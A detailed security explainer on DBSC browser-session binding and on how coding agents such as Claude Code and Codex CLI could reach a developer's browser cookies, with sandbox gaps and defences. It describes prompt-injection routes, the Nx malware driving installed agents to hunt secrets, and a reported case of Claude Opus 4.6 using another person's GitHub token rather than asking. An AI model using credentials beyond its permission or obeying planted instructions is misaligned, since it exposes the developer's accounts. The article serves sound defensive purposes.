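DBSC protects a session only if both the browser and the site support it. Google introduced a prototype in April 2024 and began an open beta for Chrome on Windows in July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). Browser support has since developed as follows:

- **Chrome on Windows.** Google's own posts disagree about the first version. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, names Chrome 145, while the April 2026 announcement names 146. Chrome's release notes describe a gradual rollout starting with 145, which probably explains the difference. Chrome needs a TPM for this, and the explainer estimated that about 60% of Windows users would get the protection, with the share growing.
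- **Chrome on macOS.** The rollout began with Chrome 147 and is also gradual. When Helme, in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, tested it, he found that Google had put his Mac in a control group, with the service that creates the keys switched off. An up-to-date Chrome on a Mac may therefore not have DBSC yet.
- **Chrome on Linux.** The Chromium code that Helme quotes turns DBSC on by default only on Windows. Chrome's developers say they will eventually support every platform. For now Linux has only software keys for testing, according to Corbado, a company with a commercial interest in login technology.
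- **Edge.** Microsoft helped design the standard and ran its own trial, which Microsoft's *Device Bound Session Credentials* lists as expiring in October 2025. Corbado reports that Edge now lists the feature in version 147.
- **Firefox and Safari.** Neither Mozilla nor Apple's WebKit team had given Chrome's developers a position by February 2026. Corbado found no announced implementation for Safari as of October.

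A browser without DBSC ignores the invitation to register, and the user gets an ordinary session. This makes it easy for a site to start offering DBSC, but it also means two people using the same site can have very different protection without knowing it.

Google is the largest known adopter. Its *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced general availability on 28 May for Chrome on Windows. DBSC covers personal Google accounts and Google Workspace, Google's office software for organisations. It is on by default for Workspace, and neither administrators nor users have a setting to turn it off.

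Few sites outside Google use DBSC yet. Report URI, which collects security reports from browsers on behalf of websites, has offered it at every login since 1 September 2026. In *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, Helme (2026) says he believes this is one of the first live deployments outside Google. Three weeks later, 67.7% of the site's active sessions were bound to a device. He warns that his users are mostly developers and security professionals, so other sites may see a different share.

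Report URI took just under four months to go from its first live code to covering all logins, and Helme has published the server code so that others can do it faster. Web frameworks could help more, because many sites get their sign-in code from one. *Experimental support for Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in ASP.NET Core* (Lock, 2026) describes an early version for Microsoft's web framework. Okta took part in Google's trials, but it isn't clear from the April announcement whether Okta has since turned the feature on for its customers.

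The developer with the failing test may find that only some of her three sessions are bound to her laptop. If her webmail is Gmail and she uses Chrome on Windows, that session is probably bound. Google's announcements don't list GitHub or AWS as adopters, so her code host and cloud console may not offer the same protection. She can use Chrome's developer tools to check whether a particular session is bound.

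### Has it reduced theft?

Ackerman and colleagues reported a significant reduction in theft with an early version of DBSC, which Google had rolled out over the previous year. They don't explain how Google counted thefts or what it compared them with, and neither they nor the May announcement give figures for the reduction.

Neowin's *Google is making it harder for hackers to hijack your Workspace account* reports Google's claim that theft of cookies and authentication tokens is behind 37% of successful account takeovers. Some of those tokens may belong to apps, where DBSC doesn't apply. Neither the 37% figure nor Report URI's 67.7%, which measures adoption, shows how many takeovers DBSC prevents.

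The reduction is plausible even without figures, because the protocol makes a copied cookie less useful after it expires. It is harder to know whether fewer people lose their accounts overall. Thieves who find that Google sessions in Chrome no longer work elsewhere might turn to other sites or to Firefox users, so thefts of protected sessions could fall while the total stayed the same.

Google may be able to produce much better evidence than the claim in the April announcement. Its control group on macOS uses the same browser without working DBSC, so Google could compare theft rates in that group with those among users who have the feature.

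### A program on the user's own machine

DBSC will not prevent an attacker on the user's device from temporarily accessing a session, and the specification lists this as a non-goal. The private key should stay in the hardware, but any program running as the user can probably still get signatures from it. The explainer calls this using the hardware as a "signing oracle".

The program may not need a signature. In the ten-minute example, Chrome has a new cookie by minute 10. If a program still on the laptop at minute 15 can get past Chrome's cookie encryption, it can copy that cookie, then copy the next one ten minutes later. If the user has allowed remote debugging, the program doesn't need to copy cookies at all.

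According to the specification, DBSC forces malware to act locally, where it is easier to detect and stop. Without it, an infostealer can copy the cookies in seconds and delete itself, and its operator can use them from anywhere. DBSC means the malware has to keep running on the victim's computer and misuse the account from there, which gives security software longer to notice it. Removing the malware should end the access soon afterwards.

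A coding agent doesn't face that difficulty, because it already works on the developer's machine, often for hours, and she expects it to run commands and contact websites. Its requests come from the same device as her browser's. If it used her cloud console session to delete a database, it wouldn't have to move anything off the device, so DBSC would give the site no reason to refuse the request.

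DBSC does more to limit the harm after an agent has read a cookie. If a short-lived cookie ends up in a stored conversation or a log on the vendor's servers, it is useless minutes later. The same applies if planted instructions make the agent send the cookie to an outsider. However, the outsider could instead tell the agent to carry out the theft from the laptop, which DBSC wouldn't prevent.

An agent whose tools run on a remote server with a copy of the developer's home directory is in much the same position as the thief. It can use a copied cookie until the cookie expires, but it can't get signatures from the laptop's TPM.

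One way a program on the laptop could also gain access that lasts after it has gone is to be there when the user signs in. Malware that has replaced or modified the browser by then can register a key that it controls, and the site cannot tell. An extension of DBSC for companies, called DBSC(E), is meant to prevent this by linking the session's key to a separate device key.

A program could also get around device binding through single sign-on, where an employee signs in once with an identity provider such as Okta and then opens other sites through it. Most identity providers don't ask for the password again while she is signed in. A program on her machine could therefore imitate the sign-on process to open a new session at another site, register its own key for that session, and then move the key to another device.

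To fix this, the specification has the other site accept only the key that already protects the session with the identity provider. In April 2026, Google was still extending the protocol to support this. Until the sites a developer uses adopt it, she could lose control of a cloud console that she reaches through her company's single sign-on, even if her session with the identity provider is well protected.

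## What a coding agent with home-directory read access can reach

A coding agent that can read the home directory can normally take working session cookies from Firefox, and from Chrome on a Linux machine without a keyring. On other machines, Chrome's cookies are useless without a decryption key, and whether the agent can get one depends on the operating system and the agent's sandbox. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI both have sandboxes that restrict writing far more than reading, so a developer who turns one on may still let the agent read her browser profile.

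### Default access in Claude Code and Codex CLI

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026. Without it, the operating system restricts the agent only as much as it restricts the account of the developer running it. Developers can turn the sandbox on under macOS, Linux and WSL2 (Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows), but not on native Windows. If the sandbox is on but can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the developer has set it to stop instead.

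A sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but it can read almost the whole computer. Anthropic warns that this includes credential files, and that Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect. Sandboxed commands can therefore read the browser profile unless the user lists it as protected. They can't read Safari's data if the terminal doesn't have Full Disk Access.

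Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a review of the open-source library behind this sandbox, describes the same split in release 0.0.65, which by default allows reading any file but blocks all writes. Grida also found an early Windows version in that release, so the gap on native Windows may not last.

One practical reason to leave the home directory readable is that development tools keep programs, settings and caches throughout it, and they fail in confusing ways when they can't read them. Apache Magpie, whose recommended settings block reading the home directory, lists many such failures in *Sandbox troubleshooting*. In one, Git couldn't find its hooks, the scripts that check a change before Git saves it, so it saved the change unchecked and reported no error.

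Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox and follows permission rules that Claude Code checks itself, so a sandbox setting that keeps commands out of a folder doesn't stop the tool from reading it. Local MCP servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools, also run outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access. Google's tool for connecting an agent to an open copy of Chrome is an MCP server, so it would normally run this way.

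Turning on the sandbox can remove a warning. In its auto-allow mode, Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without asking, because the sandbox limits what they can do. That makes sense for writing, but the default limits let commands read the browser profile, so a command could open the cookie file without a prompt. Anthropic writes in its account of the sandbox's design that Claude Code notifies the user immediately if Claude tries to access something outside the sandbox, but reading the profile wouldn't trigger that notice because the sandbox allows it.

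Codex CLI divides access in a similar way. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes three modes: one allows no writing, one allows reading everything but writing only inside the project, and one has no sandbox. The article is an outsider's account from May 2026, and OpenAI may have changed the modes since.

### Reading and running without writing

In Somé and Durumeric's ranking, an attacker who can run commands can also write to the profile. An agent in one of these sandboxes doesn't fit the ranking because it can read the profile and run programs but can't write outside the project.

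The limit on writing prevents some serious attacks. The agent can't edit the cookie database so that Chrome sends a cookie to the wrong site, add a false root certificate, or let a malicious site use the camera. Claude Code's sandbox also blocks changes to some project files, such as Claude Code's own settings and shell startup scripts. Otherwise, a sandboxed command could leave instructions there for a program that later runs without a sandbox.

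None of this keeps the sessions private. A command can read Firefox's cookies where they are, or copy them into the project folder, where it is allowed to write. Solita's test suggests that a copy gives the same access to the accounts as the original. With Chrome, the agent's ability to run programs matters more, because a program can request the encryption key. If the sandbox blocks that request, the agent has roughly the same access as Somé and Durumeric's read attacker. If it doesn't, the agent can read Chrome's cookies almost as easily as malware running outside a sandbox.

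### Can a sandboxed command reach the key store?

On a Mac, a program gets secrets from the Keychain through a system service, which a sandbox can block even if it lets the program read the keychain file. The best evidence about Claude Code comes from Apache Magpie's tests of version 2.1.278 on macOS 26. In those tests, GitHub's command-line program, gh, kept its access token in the Keychain. When gh tried to read the token inside the sandbox, it got nothing because the sandbox blocked the service. The tests didn't include Chrome's secret, but a program would need the same service to get it.

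If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it again outside. In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer sees a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". In auto mode, a separate model decides. If the developer has already created a rule that allows the command, Claude Code runs it outside the sandbox without asking. A developer who approves such a request to get a failing test working also removes the block on the Keychain for that command.

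Developers can also permanently exclude particular programs from the sandbox, and Apache Magpie recommends this for gh. The exception is fairly narrow, since in Magpie's tests, sending gh's output to another program or a file kept the whole command inside the sandbox. Excluding an interpreter is much riskier. Anthropic warns that Claude could write a script in the project folder and run it with the developer's full access.

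Other agents' sandboxes may not block the Keychain. Some developers allow access on purpose, so that tools such as Git can sign in without showing the agent a password. *Tighten macOS Seatbelt sandbox permissions*, a change to the code editor Zed, lets sandboxed commands contact the macOS security service, partly for the Keychain, according to a comment in the code. The Keychain still applies its own access check to any program that reaches the service. The change alone doesn't show which released versions of Zed include it.

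The evidence about Cursor, another code editor with an agent, is weaker. In *Ask mode cannot use valid gh auth, but Agent mode can*, a thread on Cursor's support forum about an April 2026 version, gh reported an invalid token inside the sandbox. A reply attributes the error to the blocked network and describes the Keychain credentials as fine. If that is right, Cursor's sandbox may have let gh read its token from the Keychain. But the reply was explaining a network problem, not reporting a test of Keychain access.

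It is still unclear whether commands run by Codex can contact the macOS Keychain service. Codex's macOS sandbox has a list of system services that commands may contact. *allow mach-lookup for com.apple.system.opendirectoryd.libinfo* added a service that looks up information about users, but that change doesn't show whether the Keychain service is also on the list.

On Linux, programs contact the keyring through a Unix socket, a connection between programs on the same machine. Claude Code's sandbox blocks these sockets with a filter that Anthropic describes as optional. Apache Magpie found that recent builds refused every Unix socket, so the filter was clearly active on its test machine. Apache Magpie didn't test the keyring, but a command that can't open a socket shouldn't be able to request a secret from the keyring. Without the filter, a sandboxed command may well be able to reach it. Claude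 Code's sandbox panel shows whether the filter is missing.

On Linux, according to Apache Magpie, only one setting lifts the block, and it opens every socket visible inside the sandbox. A developer might need that setting so that the agent can add cryptographic signatures to her commits. If her keyring is unlocked, the setting may also give the agent a way to get Chrome's secret.

### Five set-ups

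The table assumes the developer has logged in and the agent runs without a sandbox, which is the default in Claude Code. The last column covers warnings from the operating system or security software. The developer might also notice something in the agent's prompts and list of commands, although a request to run the tests doesn't show everything the tests do.

| Set-up | Is reading files enough? | What else the agent needs | Would the developer notice? |
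|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox on Linux | Yes | Nothing | Probably not |
| Chrome on Linux, no keyring | Yes | The fixed key, which is public | Probably not |
| Chrome on Linux, keyring unlocked | No | Chrome's secret from the keyring | Usually not with GNOME Keyring; other stores may ask her |
| Chrome on macOS | No | Chrome's secret from the Keychain | Normally, because macOS shows a dialog |
| Chrome on Windows, agent in WSL2 | No | A Windows program that can get past App-Bound Encryption | Perhaps, from an administrator prompt or an antivirus warning |

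On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox by default lets commands read Firefox's cookie file, so it makes almost no difference. Turning on Firefox's new database encryption might not help much, because the ordinary edition has kept the key in the same profile as the cookies.

Anthropic points out that a sandbox doesn't stop the files Claude reads from going to the company that runs the model. Reading a cookie can therefore expose it even if nobody uses it. A script could use the cookie without showing its value to the model, which would keep the value off the provider's servers but leave less in the agent's output for the developer to notice.

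When Chrome runs on Linux without a keyring, the sandbox also offers little protection, because a script can decrypt the cookies with a publicly known key and doesn't need any service that the sandbox could block.

This set-up is most common on servers and in containers, where people also often run agents unattended. A new container normally has no personal sessions. But if the developer once signed in to her company's cloud console from a browser there, perhaps to debug a test, the session may still be on the disk.

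On Linux with an unlocked keyring, a command running outside a sandbox can usually get Chrome's cookie-encryption secret from GNOME Keyring without alerting the user. If Claude Code's sandbox is on and its socket filter is active, the same command can read the encrypted cookies but shouldn't be able to get the secret. The developer may not know which case applies to her machine, because Chrome and the agent look the same in both.

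On macOS, if an agent without a sandbox requests Chrome's secret from the Keychain, the system normally shows the developer a dialog. An unfamiliar program name in that dialog might not worry her much, because she has just asked an agent to run commands. With Claude Code's sandbox on, the request shouldn't reach the Keychain, and she wouldn't see a dialog unless Claude retried outside the sandbox.

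macOS doesn't prompt the user before every read of a Keychain secret. *Skipping the lock*, by the security company Silverfort, compares two Anthropic products. When another program tries to read Claude Desktop's credentials, macOS prompts the user. But according to Silverfort, any program running as the user can read Claude Code's credentials without a prompt and can use them from another machine. Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't consider this a vulnerability and closed the report as out of scope.

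Chrome's secret should still be behind the dialog. But if Silverfort is right, a program may be able to take over the developer's Claude account even if it can't get her browser sessions without a dialog.

Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support team, writes that recent versions of macOS 26 have extra protection for the login keychain that Apple hasn't yet documented. The keychain dialog may therefore appear in different circumstances than older accounts describe.

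When Chrome runs on Windows and the agent runs in WSL2, the agent can normally open Chrome's cookie file because WSL2 makes the Windows drive available as a folder. It can't decrypt the cookie values from inside Linux, so it would have to start a Windows program, which would run outside the Linux sandbox.

In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation stated that sandboxed commands couldn't start Windows programs. By October, Anthropic had changed it to state that blocking these programs depended on the same optional filter that blocks the keyring on Linux. A developer who set up her machine using the earlier instructions may think she has this protection when she doesn't.

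Even if the agent can start a Windows program, the program still has to get past App-Bound Encryption, as some infostealers do. An agent is much less likely to do this by accident than to open a readable file. If she uses Firefox on Windows instead, the agent in WSL2 can read her cookies from the Windows drive without starting a Windows program.

In all five set-ups, the agent can use a cookie only if it can also connect to the site and the site accepts the cookie.

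### Using the browser without reading its cookies

Some settings that help an agent work can also let it control the browser directly. Suppose the developer's failing test starts a local web server. On macOS, Claude Code's sandbox blocks this by default, so she turns on a setting that allows it. Apache Magpie recommends the setting for such tests and says it doesn't add any outbound destinations.

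That is true of the internet but not of her own computer. According to Anthropic, the setting also lets commands on a Mac connect to any other service listening there, including a debugger that doesn't require a password. Grida's review found much the same. If she has started Chrome with remote debugging, the agent could use any account signed in to that debugging browser, but not her everyday sessions.

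On macOS, one application can control another by sending it messages called Apple Events. Claude Code's sandbox blocks these by default, but some sign-in tools need them. If the user allows Apple Events, sandboxed commands can start other applications outside the sandbox without a prompt. They can also send instructions to applications that are already open, though macOS asks the user to consent to that.

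Claude can also open applications and control the screen on the real desktop rather than in a sandbox. Claude Code asks permission for each application. If the developer allows access to her browser, the agent can use the sites she is signed in to as she would, and cookie encryption does not prevent this.

### Why an agent might open the profile

An agent fixing a test has no obvious reason to read browser cookies. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes Anthropic's list of possible causes of credential leaks from an agent's sandbox: "a user, a model finding a 'creative' path, or an attacker". An attacker's instructions can mislead the agent, malware already on the machine can use it, or the agent can reach the credentials while trying to do what the user asked. Each of these cases needs different defences.

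#### Instructions planted in a file or web page

Agents read a lot of text that their users didn't write, such as documentation, bug reports, web pages and code from third-party packages. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in this text, and the model may follow them as if they came from the developer.

For the attack to work, the model has to follow the planted instructions, the agent's limits have to allow each step, and the result has to reach the attacker. In the Firefox set-up, the agent may need only one command to get the cookies. With Chrome on a Mac, it would also have to get the secret, either through a dialog that the developer approves or in some other way. The same planted text could therefore work on only some developers' laptops.

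The attacker also needs a way to receive the cookie, and Anthropic warns that any network access can leak data the agent can read. Even a connection that looks safe may leak it. Willison mentions that Anthropic had overlooked a way to send data out through the address of its own file service. Claude Code needs to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so a user can't block all access to them.

In the same statement, Anthropic argues that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox if the credentials never enter it. Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, runs in a full virtual machine, a separate simulated computer. Claude Code's sandbox on a laptop doesn't provide that separation by default, so its commands can read the developer's browser profile.

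#### Malware that uses an installed agent

Malware has already used coding agents to find secrets on victims' computers. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. When someone installed one, a script looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It started any it found with permission prompts turned off and asked them to search the disk for cryptocurrency wallets and other sensitive data. The malware also collected access tokens and keys itself, and uploaded stolen data to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts.

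The script was already running with the user's rights, so it could have done the whole search itself. Using an agent probably let the attackers describe what they wanted instead of writing code to search each location. Security software may also be less likely to flag an agent that the developer installed on purpose.

The file names in the Nx attack's prompt included two kinds of browser site storage, Local Storage and IndexedDB, but not cookies. The attackers probably wanted the data that wallet extensions keep in this storage, but it can also hold websites' access tokens.

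The agent's sandbox gives little protection if the developer installs such a package herself. The install script then runs outside the sandbox and can read her files without the agent, or start the agent with different settings. If her agent installs the package in a sandboxed command, the sandbox also restricts the install script and any programs it starts. With Claude Code's defaults, the script could still read Firefox's cookies, but it shouldn't be able to get Chrome's secret from the Mac's Keychain.

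The malware from the fake Claude Code installation pages collected browser cookies itself and didn't need an agent to be present.

#### An agent trying to finish its task

An agent can also misuse a credential without being attacked. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report it published with the model in February 2026, describes a task that needed access to GitHub. The model wasn't signed in, and instead of asking the user to sign in, it found and used a personal access token that it had identified as someone else's.

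Something similar could happen if the failing test needs a signed-in account. The agent could ask the developer, create a test account, or search the disk for credentials that work. A readable Firefox session would get the agent past the error, much like the token that Opus 4.6 found.

The case involved an access token, not a browser session, so it doesn't show that an agent would open a browser profile. Tokens are easier to find and use because developers often leave them in ordinary text files and command-line tools accept them directly. Chrome encrypts its cookies, so an agent would have to deliberately take extra steps to read them. Reading Firefox's cookies with a script could take only slightly more work than using a token.

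Neither the Nx attack nor the Opus 4.6 case involved a coding agent using a session cookie from a browser profile. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened elsewhere, because a developer might never find out. The website would receive an ordinary request from her own computer, in a session she had opened herself.

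## Keeping browser sessions away from an agent

A developer can protect her browser sessions by stopping the agent from opening the cookie file, keeping the decryption key out of its reach, limiting the sites it can contact, or making the sessions less useful to anyone who copies them. Blocking the file is the best first step because it works with every browser, including Firefox, which usually has no key to protect. The other defences matter when the block is incomplete or the agent needs a signed-in browser to do its work.

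### Blocking the file

Claude Code's sandbox restricts shell commands but not the built-in file-reading tool, so a developer may need two kinds of rule. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* describes overlooking this limit as the most common mistake.

A sandbox rule stops shell commands, and any programs they start, from reading the folders it lists. A permission rule stops the file-reading tool and the simple shell commands that Claude Code recognises, such as the one that prints a file. Anthropic warns that a permission rule alone doesn't stop a Python script from opening the file, or a command from searching the whole folder without naming the file.

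When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the folders from permission rules to the sandbox's own list, so one permission rule should cover both the tool and the commands. It doesn't add folders from the sandbox's list to the permission rules.

She could also easily miss a folder, because she would have to list every browser she has used, both of Firefox's possible locations on Linux, and any sign-ins that testing tools have saved. Anthropic's broader setting, blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories, stops the file-reading tools from opening anything outside the project and any folders she adds, except some files that Claude Code needs. If the sandbox is on, shell commands normally also lose access to her home directory and other places where people keep files. These include the folder through which WSL2 reaches the Windows drive, so the setting should also protect Windows browser profiles from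 an agent in WSL2. A project's own settings can turn the block on but can't turn it off, which matters if the project came from a stranger.

Blocking an agent from reading the home directory can disrupt development tools, which keep much of what they need there. In June 2026 the software company makandra published *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, with settings that stop shell commands from reading the home directory. The settings make 13 exceptions, including the project itself, several programming tools and the configuration of GitLab's command-line program, which may well contain an access token. They also let every git command run outside the sandbox, although git has an option that makes it run any program the user names. A developer on Linux who got tired of adding exceptions might allow the whole folder for application settings, which would expose Chrome's profile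 and those of newer Firefox installations.

These rules are easy to get wrong. makandra uses a single dot to allow access to the project folder, taking the dot to mean the folder where Claude Code starts. According to Anthropic, a dot in that settings file means Claude Code's own configuration folder, so the project would stay blocked. That mistake is safe and easy to notice, but one that leaves the browser profile readable produces no error.

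OpenAI's Codex has a newer system of permission profiles, which combine file and network rules. OpenAI says these profiles can block reads of particular paths. But the system is in beta and doesn't work alongside Codex's older sandbox settings, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. If the older sandbox mode appears anywhere in the active configuration, Codex normally uses it instead of the profile.

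Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warns that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on the computer, however it was configured. A leftover older setting or a bug that OpenAI has since fixed may have caused this. Either way, this is a good reason to test a rule before relying on it. The developer can put a harmless text file in a blocked folder and ask the agent to read it, first with its file-reading tool and then with a short script. She should let the agent run the script, because commands she types into Claude Code herself usually run outside the sandbox. If Claude offers to retry outside the sandbox, she should refuse.

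#### Why a placeholder doesn't work for cookies

On Linux and WSL2, Claude Code can also hide a secret without blocking the whole file. It gives shell commands a copy of the file with a placeholder in place of the secret. A local proxy, a program that relays network traffic, then puts the real value into requests to approved sites. This works well for an access token in a text file, because the agent can use the token without seeing it. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the whole file.

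A cookie database isn't a text file, and it may exceed the feature's 8 MiB limit. Claude Code blocks the file in either case, so using the feature has the same effect as asking for a block. Chrome's cookies would cause a further problem, because the file contains encrypted values and the website needs the decrypted ones. Even a working placeholder would only stop the agent from copying the session, and the agent could still use the session at any approved site.

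### Running the agent somewhere else

Running the agent under a separate user account on the same computer needs no extra software. Ordinary file permissions can then keep the agent out of the developer's home directory. The agent's account also has its own keychain or keyring, and on Windows, DPAPI won't decrypt the developer's data for that account.

This works only if her home directory is closed to other users, which isn't so on every Linux machine, and the agent's account has no administrator rights. It also doesn't protect a copy of Chrome she has started with remote debugging on a local network port, because other accounts on the computer can normally connect to that port. The agent's account needs its own development tools, its own copy of the project and a way to hand back the changes. This inconvenience probably explains why, as Alpert observed, people do everything under one account.

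A container holds only the files that come with it and the folders the developer shares with it. Sharing the whole home directory exposes the browser profile, though it also lets the developer's tools find their usual settings. Giving the container access to the control socket of Docker, the most common program for running containers, is about as bad. Anthropic warns that anything that can send Docker commands effectively has access to the host computer.

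A virtual machine has its own operating-system kernel, so it separates the agent from the laptop more strongly than a sandbox that shares the laptop's kernel. Docker's *Default security posture* describes a virtual machine for coding agents. The agent can open the project folder and a shared collection of instructions for agents, but no other files on the laptop unless the user explicitly shares them. Docker blocks outgoing connections unless a rule allows the destination. If the user supplies a credential, a proxy outside the virtual machine adds it to the agent's requests, so the agent can't read it. The agent has administrator rights inside the virtual machine, but it can't use them to read the user's browser sessions because the browser profile isn't stored there.

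The agent can still reach her browser sessions through the project folder. If a testing tool saved her signed-in session there, the agent can read it along with the code. By default the agent can also change build scripts and Git hooks. The next time she builds the project or commits a change on her laptop, those scripts run under her own account and can read her browser profile. She therefore has to review the agent's changes, including those to files she rarely looks at, before running anything.

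Running the agent in the cloud keeps it off the developer's laptop and away from the browser sessions saved there. Anthropic says its cloud sessions run in a virtual machine that it manages, and that the GitHub token stays outside that machine. Alpert lists other advantages, such as identical set-ups for a whole team and several sessions at once. However, the developer has to make the project run on a machine without her tools or local data, which can be a lot of work for an old project.

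#### A second browser profile is not enough

Chrome profiles keep separate cookies. If a developer creates a second profile for her personal accounts, a website she opens in the first can't detect that she is signed in to her bank in the second, and an extension she installs in one isn't active in the other. She might assume that an agent working on her company's code can't reach her personal profile either.

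Separate browser profiles belong to the same user account, so a program on the user's computer, including a shell command run by the agent, can read both profiles' folders. The profiles also share an encryption key, so a program with that key can decrypt the cookies in both. A second profile is still useful when the agent works through the browser, because it can hold only the accounts the agent needs.

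### Protecting the key

Even if the agent can read Chrome's cookie file, the sessions are safe as long as it can't get the encryption key. On Linux, the developer first has to make sure that Chrome uses a keyring. If she installs one later, she should sign out of her accounts and sign in again, because older cookies may still be encrypted with the publicly known key that Chrome uses without a keyring.

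An unlocked keyring protects cookies only if the agent's sandbox blocks access to it, and makandra's settings may undo that block by allowing access to every Unix socket so that tests can reach a database. The settings also stop shell commands from reading the cookie file, so getting Chrome's secret from the keyring wouldn't be much use on its own. But a developer who copied only the socket setting would lose the keyring's protection and might never realize that the setting was the cause.

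On a Mac, the user should refuse any unexpected request for "Chrome Safe Storage". The worst likely result is that a tool fails and the user has to find out why. The user can also turn off Claude Code's offer to retry failed commands outside the sandbox, so that they don't restore access to the Keychain by approving a retry when tired. Some commands will then fail until the user runs them manually.

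None of this helps an ordinary Firefox user, who has to rely on blocking the file or moving the agent elsewhere.

### Limiting the network

A copied cookie is harmful only if someone can send it to a website. According to OpenAI, Codex normally gives commands no network access in the mode that lets them write to the project. Claude Code starts with no approved sites, and in manual mode it prompts the developer when a sandboxed command tries to reach a new one. A plain "Yes" approves the site for the rest of the session.

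These limits protect sessions one site at a time. Suppose the developer approves only the registry her project downloads packages from. A sandboxed command that has her webmail cookie can't connect to the webmail site to use it, or to an outsider's server to send it there.

If she also approves GitHub, perhaps because one package comes from there, the agent can use her GitHub session, provided it has the cookie. It can also send other secrets out through GitHub, for example by putting the webmail cookie in a public repository. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains such as github.com can let data leak. The sandbox's proxy also checks only the site name that a program gives, so a program may be able to reach a different site by giving a misleading name.

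The list doesn't apply to Claude Code's built-in tool for fetching web pages, which has its own rules. A fetch can also send data out, since the address of a page can contain a secret. A developer who wants to limit network access therefore has to set both the list and the fetch tool's rules, just as she does with files. At first she will be interrupted often, because every new package source or documentation site needs a decision. People who get many prompts tend to approve them without much thought, so preparing a short list in advance is probably safer.

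### Making the sessions less useful

Signing out is the simplest defence, and it doesn't depend on the agent or its settings. The developer has to use the site's own sign-out button, because closing the tab or deleting the cookie doesn't end the session. If she signs out of her cloud console before starting the agent, she has to sign in again later, but signing out of webmail is more annoying because she probably checks it all day.

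Unless the account has a second factor, signing out may not help much if the user keeps the password saved in the browser, especially in Firefox without a Primary Password.

Shorter sessions cause similar inconvenience, which affects the whole company if an administrator sets them. They help most when someone tries to use a leaked cookie later, and hardly at all when an agent uses the session while the user is working. DBSC has the same limitation, but the user doesn't notice it, so there is no reason to avoid a site or browser that offers it.

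A site that asks for the password or second factor again before a dangerous action protects against an agent on the same computer, unless an earlier confirmation is still in effect. For example, a developer who has just added an SSH key is still in GitHub's sudo mode, so she should wait for it to end, or sign out, before she leaves an agent running. A similar check before anyone deletes a database in a cloud console would be well worth the extra seconds.

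### When the agent needs a signed-in browser

Some tasks, such as fixing an error that appears only on a customer's account page, require a signed-in browser. The developer then has to decide which session to give the agent.

She could import her own cookies into a browser that the agent controls. This saves her a sign-in, but it gives the agent her full access to those sites. The copies may also stay on the disk after the task ends, perhaps without Chrome's encryption. On a Mac, the import tool needs Chrome's secret from the Keychain, so she would have to approve a dialog that she should normally refuse. If a site enforces DBSC, the imported cookie stops working within minutes. Anyone who imports cookies should take them for one site only and sign out of that session afterwards.

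Attaching the agent to her open browser, as Google's debugging tool allows, avoids the copies. DBSC keeps working, and she can watch what the agent does and disconnect it. But the agent may be able to use every site she is signed in to in that browser, and a page on one site could contain planted instructions for the agent to act on another.

A separate browser data folder removes most of that risk if she signs in to nothing else in it. Harris recommends this for all Chrome debugging, though it is inconvenient. JetBrains' debugger opens a new Chrome window without the user's extensions or settings. *Javascript Debugger*, a help page for the company's programming tools, explains how to get them back by keeping preferred browser data in a separate folder.

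The third option is an account created for the agent, with only the rights the task needs. It might be a test customer on a copy of the website, a GitHub account that can read one repository, or a cloud account that can view servers but not change them. This is the safest of the three because it limits the damage even if the agent reads the cookie, gets the key and sends the session to an outsider. It also makes the site's logs clearer, since the agent's actions appear under a different name. Alpert expects companies to give agents their own credentials for much the same reason.

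Someone has to create the account, though, keep its permissions up to date and arrange a second factor that the agent can use. Some services charge for each user. A test account may also fail to reproduce a problem that occurs only with the developer's own data. In that case, a reasonable compromise is to attach the agent to a separate browser where only her account for that service is signed in, provided she watches the agent and signs out when it finishes.

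Often the agent doesn't need a browser. If it only has to read a bug report on GitHub, a personal access token limited to the report's repository is enough, and Claude Code can hide the token behind a placeholder.

Alpert would like browsers to let users choose which sites an agent may use. Browser makers could build this restriction on the separation browsers already keep between different sites' cookies, but it would be hard to enforce from an outside program. The restriction would make attaching an agent to a browser much safer, although the agent could still do anything the user can do on the chosen sites.

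### One developer's laptop

Suppose the developer with the failing test uses Chrome on a Mac and runs Claude Code from Terminal. She is signed in to her code host, her cloud console and her webmail, and the test needs a signed-in user. She could set things up like this:

| Defence | What it removes | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the sandbox and block reads outside the project | The cookie file, for both the file-reading tool and sandboxed commands | Time spent finding tools that no longer work and adding exceptions |
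| Turn off retries outside the sandbox | An easy way around the block | She has to run some commands herself |
| Remove Terminal's Full Disk Access | Safari's data, including for programs outside the sandbox | Some backup or maintenance scripts may stop working |
| Refuse unexpected Keychain requests | Chrome's key | An occasional failed tool |
| Approve only the package registry | Most ways to send a cookie away or use it | A decision each time the agent needs another site |
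| Create a test user for the failing test | The need for her own session | Setting up the user and keeping it working |
| Sign out of the cloud console after use | The session that could do the most immediate damage | Another sign-in, with a second factor, each time |

Blocking reads of the browser profile and using a test user matter most. With reads blocked, the agent can't open the profile in the ordinary way, and with a test user it has no reason to try.

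She keeps GitHub off the list of approved sites, and reads the finished changes before uploading them herself. She stays signed in to webmail because signing out several times a day would bother her more than the remaining risk. If the test needs a local web server, she closes any copy of Chrome she has open for debugging before she allows local connections.

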